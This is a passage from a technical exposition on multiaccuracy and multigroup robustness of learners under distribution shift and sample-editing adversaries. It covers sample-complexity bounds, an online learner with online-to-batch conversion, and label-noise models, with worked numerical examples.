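For the group C with 30% of the population and a positive rate of 0.4, let e₁ be 0.01 and e₂ be 0.005. Starting from all zeros, the average on C is at most 0.005 and can rise by at most 0.13, so it ends no higher than 0.135. Starting from all ones, the average is at least 0.295 and can fall by at most 0.19, so it ends no lower than 0.105. The correct value is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so p is within 0.015 of it.

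The proof works because robustness limits how much the predictions can change when the labels change. As the labels in C go from all 0 to all 1, the average prediction must also go from about 0 to about 1, and it can never change by more than the average label does. So when 40% of the labels in C are positive, the average prediction has to be about 0.4. If it were much higher, it would already have risen by more than the average label, and if it were much lower, it would have to do so on the way to 1.

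The proof doesn't need uniform convergence for a shift adversary, because the terms in Definition 4.2 are already probabilities under D. The published version compares edited samples, so Hu and colleagues must convert sample counts into population rates, which adds to the error.

The converse can also show that an algorithm isn't robust without requiring anyone to design a corruption. The proof uses accuracy in expectation only on D₀ and D₁, so the algorithm only needs to be accurate when all labels are the same. Empirical risk minimisation over the two predictors "always 0" and "always 1" meets this condition perfectly. But if 52% of labels are positive both in C and overall, it will almost always predict 1 for everyone. If C contains 30% of the population, the signed error on C is then 0.3 × (0.52 − 1) = −0.144, so the algorithm can't be robust with any slack below 0.144. More generally,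 if a learner's signed error on some group is regularly 0.03 on clean data, its slack must be at least 0.03 − e₂.

### Why the converse needs accuracy in expectation

The algorithm that always returns 0.5 shows that robustness alone doesn't imply multiaccuracy. So does a more reasonable algorithm, which first finds a multiaccurate predictor and then moves every prediction halfway towards 0.5. This halves every change in the predictions, so the algorithm is robust with half the original slack. But it isn't multiaccurate, because its average prediction is about 0.7 in a group where 90% of people have label 1. It also fails the condition on overall accuracy, since it predicts about 0.25 for everyone when all labels are 0.

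Accuracy in expectation isn't enough by itself either. A learner that predicts its sample's share of positive labels for everyone is right on average over the population. Suppose C makes up 20% of the population and half its members have label 1, while the positive rate among everyone else falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The overall rate falls from 0.58 to 0.42, and so does every prediction in C. The average prediction on C, weighted by C's share of the population, moves by 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, although nothing in C has changed.

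### What the near-equivalence implies

If the family includes the whole population as one of its groups, a multiaccurate algorithm with error ε is also accurate in expectation with error ε, and it is multigroup robust with a slack of 2ε. By the converse, any algorithm with these two properties is multiaccurate with error 3ε. So for algorithms that are accurate in expectation, multiaccuracy and multigroup robustness are equivalent up to a factor of three in the error.

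When the positive rate of the group with 30% of the population rose from 0.4 to 0.5, a slack of 0.01 in the comparison with D allowed the group's average prediction to fall to 0.267. If the algorithm is also accurate in expectation, with e₂ = 0.01, its average prediction for the group on the altered data must be within 0.02/0.3, or about 0.067, of 0.5. Definition 4.2 rules out the fall because it covers every pair of distributions, so the altered data must also be compared with data whose labels are all zeros and data whose labels are all ones.

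Therefore, no algorithm can have both properties and also resist errors inside a group. If false records raise a group's positive rate, the algorithm's predictions for that group must rise too. Filtering out such errors requires outside information about which records to distrust, because a real change could have produced the same labels.

Because of the converse, results about how hard multiaccuracy is to achieve also apply to robustness. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single multiaccurate predictor can predict individual labels poorly. However, *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) proves that an algorithm that can produce a multiaccurate predictor for any labels can be used for agnostic learning. On the order of 1/ε⁵ calls to the algorithm, each with an error on the order of ε², are enough to learn with error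 ε. An efficient algorithm that is robust and accurate in expectation for a rich family of groups would therefore also solve agnostic learning efficiently for that family, a task that *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* describes as notoriously hard.

A learner that is robust with slack e₁ and accurate in expectation with error e₂ needs at least as many samples as multiaccuracy with error e₁ + e₂ requires.

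## How many samples does a learner need against a shift in distribution?

For the hardest families of N groups, multigroup robustness to distribution shift requires on the order of (log N)/ε² examples, where ε is the slack. Halving the slack quadruples the required sample, while squaring the number of groups doubles it. Multiaccuracy has upper and lower bounds of this order, which Lemma 5.4 and its converse extend to robustness. The lower bound applies only to learners that are also accurate in expectation.

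### Why it isn't enough to know the averages

Estimating the average label in every group already takes about this many examples. Fix a group and average y over the sample, counting people outside the group as zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the result differs from the population value by more than a with probability at most 2exp(−2na²). A union bound over N groups then shows that

> n = ln(2N/δ)/(2a²)

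examples give all the averages to within a, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 groups, a = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 41,000 examples.

If a learner also knew the probability D(x) of every input, it could find predictions whose weighted average on each group is within a of the estimate. These conditions are linear inequalities, and a solution exists because the Bayes-optimal predictor satisfies them all. Any solution is multiaccurate with error 2a.

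The learner in Definition 4.2 doesn't know D(x), and a predictor can match every group's average on the sample without matching it in the population. Suppose no input occurs twice in the sample, and a predictor returns the recorded label for each input in the sample and 0 for every other input. This predictor matches the sample perfectly in every group, but if the population contains many more distinct inputs than the sample, it predicts 0 for nearly everyone.

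### An online learner

A learner can avoid this problem by predicting each label before seeing it. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) do this in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* with a standard online algorithm, which becomes very simple when the goal is only multiaccuracy.

The algorithm goes through the sample one example at a time. For each group C it keeps a running error R(C), the sum of label minus prediction over the members of C so far. A positive R(C) means that predictions in C have been too low. When the next person x arrives, the algorithm computes

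> H(x) = ∑ (exp(ηR(C)) − exp(−ηR(C)))

where the sum runs over the groups that contain x, and η > 0 is a fixed learning rate. It predicts 1 if H(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. The two exponentials are weights on two *signed groups*, one for the error "C is too low" and one for "C is too high".

Here are four rounds with two groups, women and people over 65:

| Person | Prediction | Label | Running error, women | Running error, over 65 |
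|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman over 65 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman under 65 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man over 65 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman over 65 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If a person's groups have errors in opposite directions, the error larger in magnitude determines the prediction. With η = 0.1, if a person belongs to one group with running error 30 and another with −50, the first contributes about 20 and the second about −148, so the prediction is 0.

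To see why no running error can get large, let W be the total weight of all 2N signed groups. It starts at 2N, because every running error starts at zero. Suppose a signed group's error changes by z in some round, where z lies between −1 and 1. Because the exponential function is convex, the group's weight grows by a factor of at most cosh η + z·sinh η. Summed over all signed groups, the terms with z come to

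> sinh η × (label − prediction) × H(x)

This is never positive, because the prediction is 1 when H(x) is positive and 0 otherwise, and every label lies between 0 and 1. So W grows by a factor of at most cosh η ≤ exp(η²/2) per round.

After n rounds W is at most 2N·exp(η²n/2), and no single weight can exceed W. Taking logarithms gives η|R(C)| ≤ ln(2N) + η²n/2. The best choice of η is √(2 ln(2N)/n), and then

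> |R(C)|/n ≤ √(2 ln(2N)/n)

for every group. With 100 groups and 100,000 examples, the right side is about 0.01. This bound involves no probability and holds for any sequence of examples. Lu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a wider class of tests, which may also depend on the predicted value.

### From many rules to one predictor

Before round t, the running errors determine a prediction for every possible input, not only for the one that arrives. Call this rule s_t. The learner returns the average of its n rules:

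> p(x) = (s_1(x) + … + s_n(x))/n

Each rule predicts only 0 or 1, so p(x) is the fraction of rules that predict 1 for x.

The signed group error is linear in the predictor, so err(p, D) is the average of the errors err(s_t, D). Rule s_t depends only on the first t − 1 examples, which makes example t a fresh test of it. Given those earlier examples, err(s_t, D) is exactly the expected change in R(C) in round t. The difference between err(p, D) and R(C)/n is therefore an average of n terms, each with mean zero given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, limits this difference to √(2 ln(2N/δ)/n) for all groups at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding the two bounds gives

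> |err(p, D)| ≤ √(8 ln(2N/δ)/n)

so 8 ln(2N/δ)/ε² examples are enough for multiaccuracy with error ε. The memorising predictor fails because nothing tests it on fresh examples, whereas each example here tests a rule that the learner fixed before seeing it.

This technique is called *online-to-batch conversion*. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) use it for stricter conditions and return a randomized predictor. One can build a randomized predictor here too, by picking one of the n rules at random for each new person. Because each group's error is linear, replacing the random pick with the average of the n rules leaves that error unchanged and makes the algorithm deterministic, as Definition 4.2 requires.

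By Lemma 5.4, robustness with slack ε and failure probability δ follows from multiaccuracy with error ε/2 and failure probability δ/2. This takes

> n = 32 ln(4N/δ)/ε²

examples. Hu and colleagues prove a bound that grows as log N/ε⁴ for their own algorithm, which post-processes an existing model and also withstands a sample adversary.

The failure probability δ appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing it from 5% to 0.05% requires as many extra examples as multiplying the number of groups by 100.

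But the computation can be long even when the sample is small. To evaluate p for one person, a direct implementation must compute n sums, each over all the groups that contain the person, which is easy with a hundred groups but impractical with a billion.

### Why fewer examples can't be enough

The lower bound uses a construction in which errors can't cancel. There are d equally likely inputs, and each of their 2^d subsets is a group. Each input's rate of positive labels is either 1/2 + 10ε or 1/2 − 10ε, and the learner doesn't know which. For ε = 0.01, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4.

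If half the inputs have rate 0.4 and half have rate 0.6, predicting 1/2 for everyone gives the right average over the whole population. But the inputs with rate 0.6 also form a group. Weighted by the group's share of the population, its signed error is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

Suppose p is multiaccurate with error ε on this family. The inputs whose predictions are too low form one group, and those whose predictions are too high form another. Each group's errors add at most ε to the population average, so the average distance between p(x) and the true rate is at most 2ε.

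We now guess the higher rate for an input x if p(x) is above 1/2 and the lower rate otherwise. Whenever the guess is wrong, p(x) is at least 10ε from the true rate. Since the average distance is at most 2ε, at most a fifth of the guesses are wrong.

A learner needs data on nearly every input to get four fifths of its guesses right, because the labels of one input carry no information about another's rate. Each input appears about n/d times in the sample. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, a majority vote among 11 labels picks the right rate about 75% of the time. For ε = 0.005 the rates are 0.45 and 0.55, and the same reliability takes about 45 labels. The number of labels needed per input grows as 1/ε², so the total grows as d/ε².

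Lu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the sample size n by comparing two populations that differ only in the rate of one input. If n is below a certain constant times d/ε², samples from the two populations are so similar that no procedure can identify the rate much better than a coin toss. If a learner is multiaccurate with probability at least 2/3, at most 1/5 of its guesses are wrong when it succeeds, and all of them may be wrong when it fails. Its expected share of wrong guesses is therefore at most 2/3 × 1/5 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/15. This is further below one half than such a small sample allows, so the learner needs at least that constant times d/ε² samples.

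The family has N = 2^d groups, so d = log₂ N, and multiaccuracy takes on the order of (log N)/ε² examples. Randomizing the learner or the predictor doesn't help, since the proof covers both cases.

Lu and colleagues credit this bound to Gibbs and Tibshirani, who proved a more general version. Both papers use tests with values 1 and −1 instead of groups. Such a test adds up the errors on one group and subtracts the errors on its complement. Its value is at most twice the larger of the two groups' errors, so switching from tests to groups changes only the constant.

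### The same bound for robust learners

Suppose a learner is robust with slack e₁ and accurate in expectation with error e₂, and each guarantee fails with probability at most 1/12. By the converse, the learner is multiaccurate with error e₁ + e₂, except with probability at most 1/3. It therefore needs on the order of log N/(e₁ + e₂)² examples on the family of all subsets. If e₁ and e₂ are both at most ε, it needs on the order of log N/ε² examples, which matches the upper bound up to a constant.

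The number of examples needed includes a factor of log N only when a learner must be both robust and accurate in expectation. A learner that always predicts 0.5 is robust and needs no examples. A learner that predicts the sample's share of positive labels for everyone is accurate in expectation, and it needs about 18,000 examples for an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many groups there are.

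### Sample sizes

The third and fourth columns of the table give log N/ε² without any constant, so they show only orders of magnitude. The last two columns give the number of examples that the proof above shows is enough for δ = 0.05.

| Groups | log N | Order of magnitude, slack 0.05 | Order of magnitude, slack 0.01 | Proven sufficient, slack 0.05 | Proven sufficient, slack 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
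| 10 | 2.3 | 900 | 23,000 | 86,000 | 2.1 million |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1,800 | 46,000 | 115,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3,700 | 92,000 | 174,000 | 4.3 million |

The proven sample sizes are about 50 to 90 times larger than the rate. Much of this gap arises because the proof adds up worst cases. It assumes that the online error and the sampling error are both as large as possible and point in the same direction, and it assumes the same about the errors of p and p'. The constant in the lower bound is far below 1, so the theory shows how the sample size scales but not how many records a particular survey needs.

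The required sample grows with log N, where N is the number of groups, so a learner can handle a very large family of groups. Suppose the groups are all the intersections of ten yes/no attributes. Each group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, and log N is about 11. With twenty attributes there are about 3.5 billion groups, but log N is only about 22. The required sample doubles, while the number of cells (combinations of values for all the attributes) grows about a thousandfold. A multiaccurate learner doesn't need data in every cell, because it can be wrong about most of them as long as the errors cancel within each group.

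### Easier families and infinite families

The rate log N/ε² describes the worst family of a given size, and many families need fewer samples. If 100 groups don't overlap and each has 1% of the population, every algorithm satisfies Definition 4.2 with a slack of 0.01, even without data. Heavy overlap can also reduce the number of samples needed. For example, there are about 36,500 groups of the form "older than a" if a is any age in days up to 100 years. Neighbouring groups contain nearly the same people, so controlling the error on one nearly controls it on the next.

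The *VC dimension* measures this redundancy. A family *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every subset, some group contains all the inputs in that subset and no others from the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. The age groups have a VC dimension of 1, because no group contains the younger of two people without the older. A family of N groups has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, because shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d groups.

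Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that for any family of groups with finite VC dimension d, some distribution forces a learner with n samples to have a multiaccuracy error of at least a constant times √(d/n). The proof puts all the probability on d inputs that the family shatters, meaning that each subset of those inputs is picked out by some group. They note that their lower bound matches an upper bound by Okoroafor and colleagues up to powers of logarithms.

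One can also get an upper bound from the online learner by first replacing an infinite family with a finite one:

1. Set aside half the sample and ignore its labels. By a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a family of VC dimension d can divide m inputs in at most (em/d)^d different ways when m is at least d.
2. Keep one group for each of these ways. With high probability, every group in the original family then differs from one of the kept groups only on a set whose probability is on the order of d·log(m)/m. The two groups' signed errors can't differ by more than this probability.
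3. Run the online learner on the other half of the sample with only the kept groups. The logarithm of their number is at most d·log(em/d).

The resulting sample size is on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension, even if the family is infinite. If the VC dimension is infinite, the lower bound applies for every value of d, so no sample size is enough. Definition 4.2 assumes a finite set of inputs, so the family must also be finite. The VC dimension still matters there because a finite family can be far too large for log N to be useful. With a million possible inputs, log N is about 700,000 for the family of all subsets.

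The VC dimension also shows that the worst case can occur in an ordinary family, such as all intersections of k yes/no attributes. Suppose there are k people, and person i has every attribute except attribute i. Any subset of them can be picked out by requiring exactly the attributes that the people outside it lack. The family therefore shatters these k people, and robustness takes on the order of k/ε² examples in the worst case. Since log N is about 1.1k, the rate log N/ε² can't be improved by more than a constant factor for this family.

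Prior knowledge about the labels can also reduce the number of examples. *Comparative Learning* (2022) studies a *realizable* version of multiaccuracy, in which the true labelling rule belongs to a known class, and proves a lower bound that depends on both this class and the tests. But Definition 4.2 covers every pair of distributions, so the altered data would also have to follow a rule in the known class. There is little reason to expect this when the alterations come from data-entry errors or insincere survey answers.

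### What small groups cost

To limit the error per member to α in a group with share γ of the population, the slack must be αγ. Putting this into log N/ε² gives

> log N/(α²γ²)

For 100 groups, a share of 2% and an error of 5 percentage points per member, this is about 4.6 million examples.

The number of samples needed is actually much lower, because a group's running error changes only when one of its members arrives. Over n rounds that happens about γn times, so the error can grow like √(γn) instead of √n. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* relies on an online learner by Noarov and colleagues with this property. For a group with m examples, the summed error is at most a constant times (L + √(mL)), where L is roughly log(Nn). One way to get such a bound is to give each group its own learning rate, larger for smaller groups, so that errors in smaller groups change the rules more.

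With m = γn, the error per member is on the order of √(L/(γn)) once the group has more than about L examples. Keeping it below α takes on the order of

> log N/(α²γ)

examples, if we ignore the logarithm of n. In the example above this is about 92,000 instead of 4.6 million. About 1,800 of these examples come from the group itself, which is also the table's order of magnitude for a whole population with 100 groups and a slack of 0.05.

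Any learner that gets the group's average right needs the remaining factor of 1/γ. Estimating a single rate to within α takes on the order of 1/α² examples from the group, and only about γn examples in a sample of n come from the group.

The finer bound carries over to robustness because the proof of Lemma 5.4 treats each group separately. The slack for a group C is the sum of the errors of p and p' on C, so each group can have its own slack. If a group's share is about γ in both distributions, its slack is on the order of √(γ·log N/n). With 92,000 examples and 100 groups, this is about 0.005 for a group with half the population and 0.001 for a group with 2%. Dividing by the group's share gives the slack per member, which is about 1 percentage point for the larger group and 5 for the smaller one.

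## What can be guaranteed if the adversary edits the sample itself?

A *sample adversary* reads the finished dataset and then changes any records it chooses. Multiaccuracy on i.i.d. data does not guarantee robustness against this adversary, but Hu and colleagues prove that two other conditions together do. The learner must match the average label in every group of whatever dataset it receives, and it must choose its predictor from a class simple enough that sample averages are reliable for every predictor in it.

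### The definition for edited samples

In Definition 4.1, a clean sample S consists of n inputs drawn independently from D, with any labels at all. The adversary sees S and turns it into S', a sample of m records, by relabeling, adding or deleting records. The learner returns p for S and p' for S'. It is *multigroup robust* if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n inputs, every group C in the family satisfies

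> |∑ D(x)·(p(x) − p'(x))| ≤ |P − P'|/n + A/n + ε

whatever the labels are and whatever the adversary does. The sum runs over the inputs in C. P and P' are the numbers of records in C with label 1 in S and in S'. A is the number of records that the adversary adds to C plus the number that it deletes from C. Changing one input in C into another counts as a deletion and an addition.

Suppose S has 10,000 records, of which 2,000 belong to C, and half of those have label 1.

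| Edit | \|P − P'\|/n | A/n | Bound without slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel 100 members of C from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Relabel 100 members from 0 to 1 and 100 others from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete 100 members with label 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Add 100 invented members with label 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Delete 4,000 of the 8,000 people outside C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes the survey in which half the people outside C don't answer. Definition 4.2 gave no protection there, because C's share of the data rose from 20% to a third. Definition 4.1 compares numbers of records, not shares, and divides both counts by the size of the clean sample, so missing records outside C add nothing to C's bound.

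### What the adversary gains by seeing the sample

A shift adversary must choose D' before the sample is drawn. Suppose empirical risk minimisation chooses between "always 0" and "always 1" using a sample of 10,000 from a population whose labels split evenly. To be about 98% sure of getting "always 0", a shift adversary must change 1% of the labels, or about 100 records. A sample adversary can count the positives first. It changes nothing if they are in the minority, and about 40 labels on average otherwise.

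An adversary that sees the sample can also break a learner that is robust against every shift adversary. The proof of Lemma 5.4 assumes that p' is multiaccurate on the altered distribution D'. An edited sample doesn't consist of independent draws from any distribution, so there is no D' for which the learner's guarantee holds.

The online learner from the previous section fails in this way. Let the family contain a group C with 10% of the population and the group of everyone. Every member of C has label 0, and everyone else has label 1. On clean data the learner predicts almost exactly 0 for members of C. Now the adversary relabels each outsider whose record comes immediately before a member's record, which changes about 9% of all labels and none in C. Seven rounds might go as follows:

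| Record | Label received | Running error for everyone, before the round | Current rule's prediction for members of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outsider | 0 (edited) | 1 | 1 |
| Member | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider | 0 (edited) | 1 | 1 |
| Member | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whenever a member arrives, the current rule correctly predicts 0, so the running error for C stays at zero. But the learner returns the average of all its rules, and a rule predicts 1 for members whenever its own record and the one before it both come from outsiders. This happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds. The final predictor therefore predicts about 0.81 on average for members of C instead of 0, although nobody changed their records. Weighted by C's share, the change is 0.081, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

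The online learner's guarantee required each new record to be a fresh test of the current rule. Here the adversary knows which record comes next and adjusts the rule just before it arrives. Shuffling the records at random would prevent this, but Definition 4.1 covers deterministic algorithms, and an adversary can anticipate a fixed shuffle.

### Matching the averages in the data received

All members of C in the edited sample have label 0, yet the final predictor gives them 0.81. A learner would detect this failure if it checked its final predictor against that sample.

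Hu and colleagues call a learner *empirically multiaccurate* with error e₁ if, given any dataset, it outputs a predictor for which the sum of label minus prediction over each group's records is at most e₁ times the size of the dataset, in absolute value. The condition doesn't involve probability or a distribution, so it applies whatever the dataset's origin.

Lemma 5.6 shows that p and p' then have similar averages on the clean sample. Write S(p) for the sum of p over the records of S that belong to C, and S(y) for the sum of their labels, and likewise for S'. Then

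> S(p') − S(p) = [S(p') − S'(p')] + [S'(p') − S'(y)] + [S'(y) − S(y)] + [S(y) − S(p)]

The first bracket applies the same predictor to two lists of people. Records present in both lists cancel, and each added or deleted record contributes at most 1, so this bracket is at most A. The second is at most m·e₁, because p' matches the altered sample. The third is the net change in positive labels, P' − P. The last is at most n·e₁, because p matches the clean sample. Dividing by n gives

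> |S(p') − S(p)|/n ≤ |P − P'|/n + A/n + (1 + m/n)·e₁

The ratio m/n appears because the learner's tolerance on S' is a fraction of m records, while the definition counts in units of n.

### From the sample to the population

Lemma 5.6 compares the two predictors on the people in S, but Definition 4.1 compares them on the whole population, and the two comparisons can disagree completely. For example, the memorising predictor from the previous section could give everyone outside the sample the majority label instead of 0. It would still match the sample perfectly. In a sample of 10,000 with 5,010 positives, changing 11 labels outside C from 1 to 0 makes 0 the majority label. The predictions for the sampled members of C stay the same, but the prediction for every other member of C changes from 1 to 0.

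The remedy is to limit the class of predictors that the learner can return. Definition 5.7 says that a class has *uniform convergence* with error e₂ and failure probability δ₂ if a sample of n independent draws is, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, representative in two ways:

- For every predictor in the class and every group C, the average prediction on C over the sample is within e₂ of its population value.
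- For every group C, the average label is too.

Both averages count people outside C as zero. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound give the required n. With 100 groups, e₂ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.05, a single predictor requires about 45,000 records, and a class of a million predictors requires about 111,000.

The condition has to cover the whole class because the adversary chooses its edits after seeing S. A predictor fixed in advance would probably have a representative average on S. But among many predictors there may be one whose average on S is far off, and the adversary could edit the data so that the learner returns it. There are too many possible edits to analyze separately, since 10,000 records can be relabeled in 2^10,000 ways. The condition handles them all because every edit leads the learner to some predictor in the class, and S is representative for every predictor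 in the class.

Hu and colleagues point out that this is a stronger use of uniform convergence than the usual one, in which the learner trains on the i.i.d. data. Here the adversary could replace every record in S before the learner receives the sample, and the proof would still use the original S to measure p'. Other ways of relating sample averages to population averages, such as testing each rule on fresh records, require the learner's own data to be i.i.d.

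Theorem 5.8 combines the two conditions. For each of p and p', moving from the sample to the population costs at most e₂. A learner that is empirically multiaccurate with error e₁, and whose output class has uniform convergence with error e₂ and failure probability δ₂, is therefore multigroup robust with slack

> (1 + m/n)·e₁ + 2e₂

and failure probability δ₂. On unedited i.i.d. data it is also multiaccurate, with error e₁ + 2e₂. By Lemma 5.4, it is then robust against shift adversaries too.

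If e₁ and e₂ are both 0.002, the slack is 0.008 when the adversary keeps the sample the same size, 0.01 when it doubles the sample, and 0.026 when it makes the sample ten times as large. Definition 4.1 fixes ε before the adversary chooses m, so the theorem satisfies the definition only if m/n is bounded. A learner that knows n could compensate by matching the averages more closely in larger samples.

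The same steps bound the bias of p' on the clean population, if the clean labels also come from D. The signed group error of p' on C is at most

> |P − P'|/n + A/n + (m/n)·e₁ + 2e₂

in absolute value. Someone who has only the edited data can use this bound without knowing p.

The two conditions conflict to some extent. The class must contain a predictor that matches the group averages of any possible dataset, yet it must be simple enough for uniform convergence. With ten groups that don't overlap, a simple learner meets both conditions by predicting each group's average label in the data it receives. Then e₁ is zero, and the average of any such predictor on C is a constant times C's share. The sample average is therefore close to its population value whenever C's share of the sample is close to its share of the population. About 120,000 records bring all ten shares within 0.005 of their population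 values with 95% confidence, which gives a slack of 0.01. Overlapping groups need an algorithm that adjusts the predictions step by step, which the next section describes.

### Multiaccuracy remains necessary

Theorem 5.10 is the converse for sample adversaries, and its proof again compares the data with all-zero and all-one labels. Suppose a learner is multigroup robust with slack e₁ and accurate in expectation with error e₂. Suppose also that its output class has uniform convergence with error e₃ and contains the predictor that gives everyone 1. If the three failure probabilities are δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, the learner is multiaccurate with error

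> e₁ + e₂ + 2e₃

and failure probability 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃.

The term 2e₃ accounts for converting two counts, the positive records in C and all records in C, into population values. The second conversion requires the class to contain the all-ones predictor, whose average on C is C's share. The term 2δ₁ could be reduced to δ₁, because Definition 4.1 covers every edit of the same sample at once.

### Limiting the total amount of bad data

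Blanc determines the lowest error that a learner can guarantee when a fraction η of the whole dataset may be bad, under several models of what the adversary can do. The clean labels follow a fixed rule c\*, which belongs to a known *concept class*, a set of rules that assign 0 or 1 to each input. A predictor's error is the probability that its prediction for a random person differs from the label c\* assigns.

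Under *agnostic noise*, the adversary chooses a labelling, possibly random, that differs from c\* on at most a fraction η of the population. The learner then receives independent examples with these labels. This is a shift adversary that can change only the labels, not the inputs.

To see why learners that must predict a fixed 0 or 1 face the limit of 2η mentioned earlier, suppose two rules in the class differ on a single input, shared by a fraction 2η of the population. Under either rule, the adversary can relabel half of these people, so the learner sees an even split and can't tell which rule is true. Any fixed answer is wrong for all of them under one of the rules, so its error there is 2η. A *randomised* prediction, which is 1 with probability p(x), has error η under both rules if p(x) = 1/2 on this input.

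The example works only if many people share the same input. Blanc shows that if no input is common, one can round the random predictions to fixed ones with little extra error.

Claim 10.1 is the precise form of the equivalence, mentioned earlier, between multiaccuracy and optimal error. It covers every rule c in the class, because the learner doesn't know c\*. Let η(c) be the smallest noise rate at which an agnostic adversary could have produced the observed labels if c were the true rule. This is simply the probability that the label y differs from c(x). The claim is that the randomised prediction has error at most η(c) + ε against every c in the class if and only if, for every c,

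> average of (2c(x) − 1)·(y − p(x)) ≤ ε

The factor 2c(x) − 1 is 1 where the rule gives 1 and −1 elsewhere, so the condition is multiaccuracy with the rules of the concept class in place of groups.

The proof starts from the probability that the random prediction for x differs from c(x), which is 1 − p(x) if c(x) = 1 and p(x) if c(x) = 0. Both cases equal c(x) + p(x) − 2c(x)p(x). Similarly, c(x) + y − 2c(x)y is 1 if the label differs from c(x) and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves (2c(x) − 1)·(y − p(x)). Averaged over the population, this difference is the error against c minus η(c), and it is also the left side of the condition. The condition therefore holds for c exactly when the error against c is at most η(c) + ε. The true rule c\* is in the class and η(c\*) is at most η, so the error against c\* is at most η + ε.

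This guarantee concerns the original rule, not the labels in the data. A three-bit version of an example in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* shows the difference. Each input is three independent coin flips, and the rules in the class depend only on the number of heads. The true rule is whether heads are in the majority, but the adversary replaces the labels with the third coin, which changes 25% of them. A predictor that returns the first coin is perfectly multiaccurate, because no rule in the class distinguishes between the coins. It agrees with the majority 75% of the time, so its error against the true rule is η, as guaranteed. But it predicts the labels in the data no better than guessing, so it would be useless if those labels were real outcomes and not noise.

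### When whole records can be false

Three other noise models allow more than agnostic noise:

- Under *nasty classification noise*, the adversary sees the sample and relabels the records of its choice, about a fraction η of them.
- Under *malicious noise*, each record independently has probability η of falling under the adversary's control. The adversary can replace the whole record but can't choose which records it gets.
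- Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the sample and replaces the records of its choice, again about a fraction η. Both inputs and labels may change.

In the nasty noise model, an adversary can edit a limited number of the training examples. The table gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee, apart from a small excess that shrinks with more data.

| Noise model | Fixed predictions | Randomised predictions | Randomised, η = 10% |
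|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic or nasty classification | 2η | η | 10% |
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, unknown input distribution | 2η | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, known input distribution | 2η | η | 10% |

If the adversary can change only labels, letting it see the sample first does not change the achievable error. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc, 2024) shows that a learner for agnostic noise can be converted into one for nasty classification noise that needs a polynomially larger sample. This is consistent with the failure of the unmodified online learner above, because the conversion changes the learner.

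The rate for malicious noise comes from another even split. Suppose two rules differ on one input, and a fraction w of the population has that input. Clean records with this input make up (1 − η)w of the data. The adversary can match them with equally many records carrying the opposite label if w = η/(1 − η). A fixed prediction then risks an error of w, and a coin flip has an error of w/2. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) presents Kearns and Li's older result that no algorithm with target error ε can tolerate a malicious noise rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error of 5%, this limit is 4.8%, and randomised predictions raise it to 9.1%.

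Nasty noise is worse because the adversary can remove the most informative records. Blanc's learner is wrong on remaining clean records that make up at most η/2 of the sample, but it may also be wrong on all the removed ones, which adds η and brings the bound to 3η/2. If the learner knows the input distribution, or has a trustworthy unlabeled sample, it can detect that some kinds of people are too common or too rare in the training sample, and the error falls to η. Blanc left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve this. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives one that runs in polynomial time if it can call a procedure for empirical risk minimisation.

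No single learner is optimal for both agnostic and malicious noise. Blanc proves this with an example in which everyone has the same input and two thirds of the labels are 1. A multiaccurate predictor matches the average label and returns 2/3, which is optimal for agnostic noise. But if a third of the records are malicious, the true label could be 1 for everyone, and achieving the optimal error of 1/4 then requires a prediction of at least 3/4.

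### Bounds per group and bounds on total corruption

A bound for each group depends on where the bad data are, while a bound by total corruption limits the number of wrong predictions. Suppose C has 5% of the population, the clean labels follow a rule in the concept class, and an adversary changes 2% of all labels. A predictor that is multiaccurate for both the groups and the concept class satisfies both kinds of bound. Ignoring the small errors of multiaccuracy, they are:

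| Labels changed | Largest bias of the average prediction in C, from the group bound | Largest share of wrong predictions in C, from the total bound |
|---|---|---|
| None in C | 0 | 40% |
| 2% of C's labels, all from 0 to 1 | 2 percentage points | 40% |
| 40% of C's labels, all from 0 to 1 | 40 percentage points | 40% |
| 40% of C's labels, half in each direction | 0 | 40% |

The total bound is 40% (0.02/0.05) in every row because it allows for all the errors being in C. The group bound is much tighter when the bad data are elsewhere, but it applies only to the average. For example, in a group where half the people have label 1, predicting 0.5 for everyone gives no bias but is wrong half the time.

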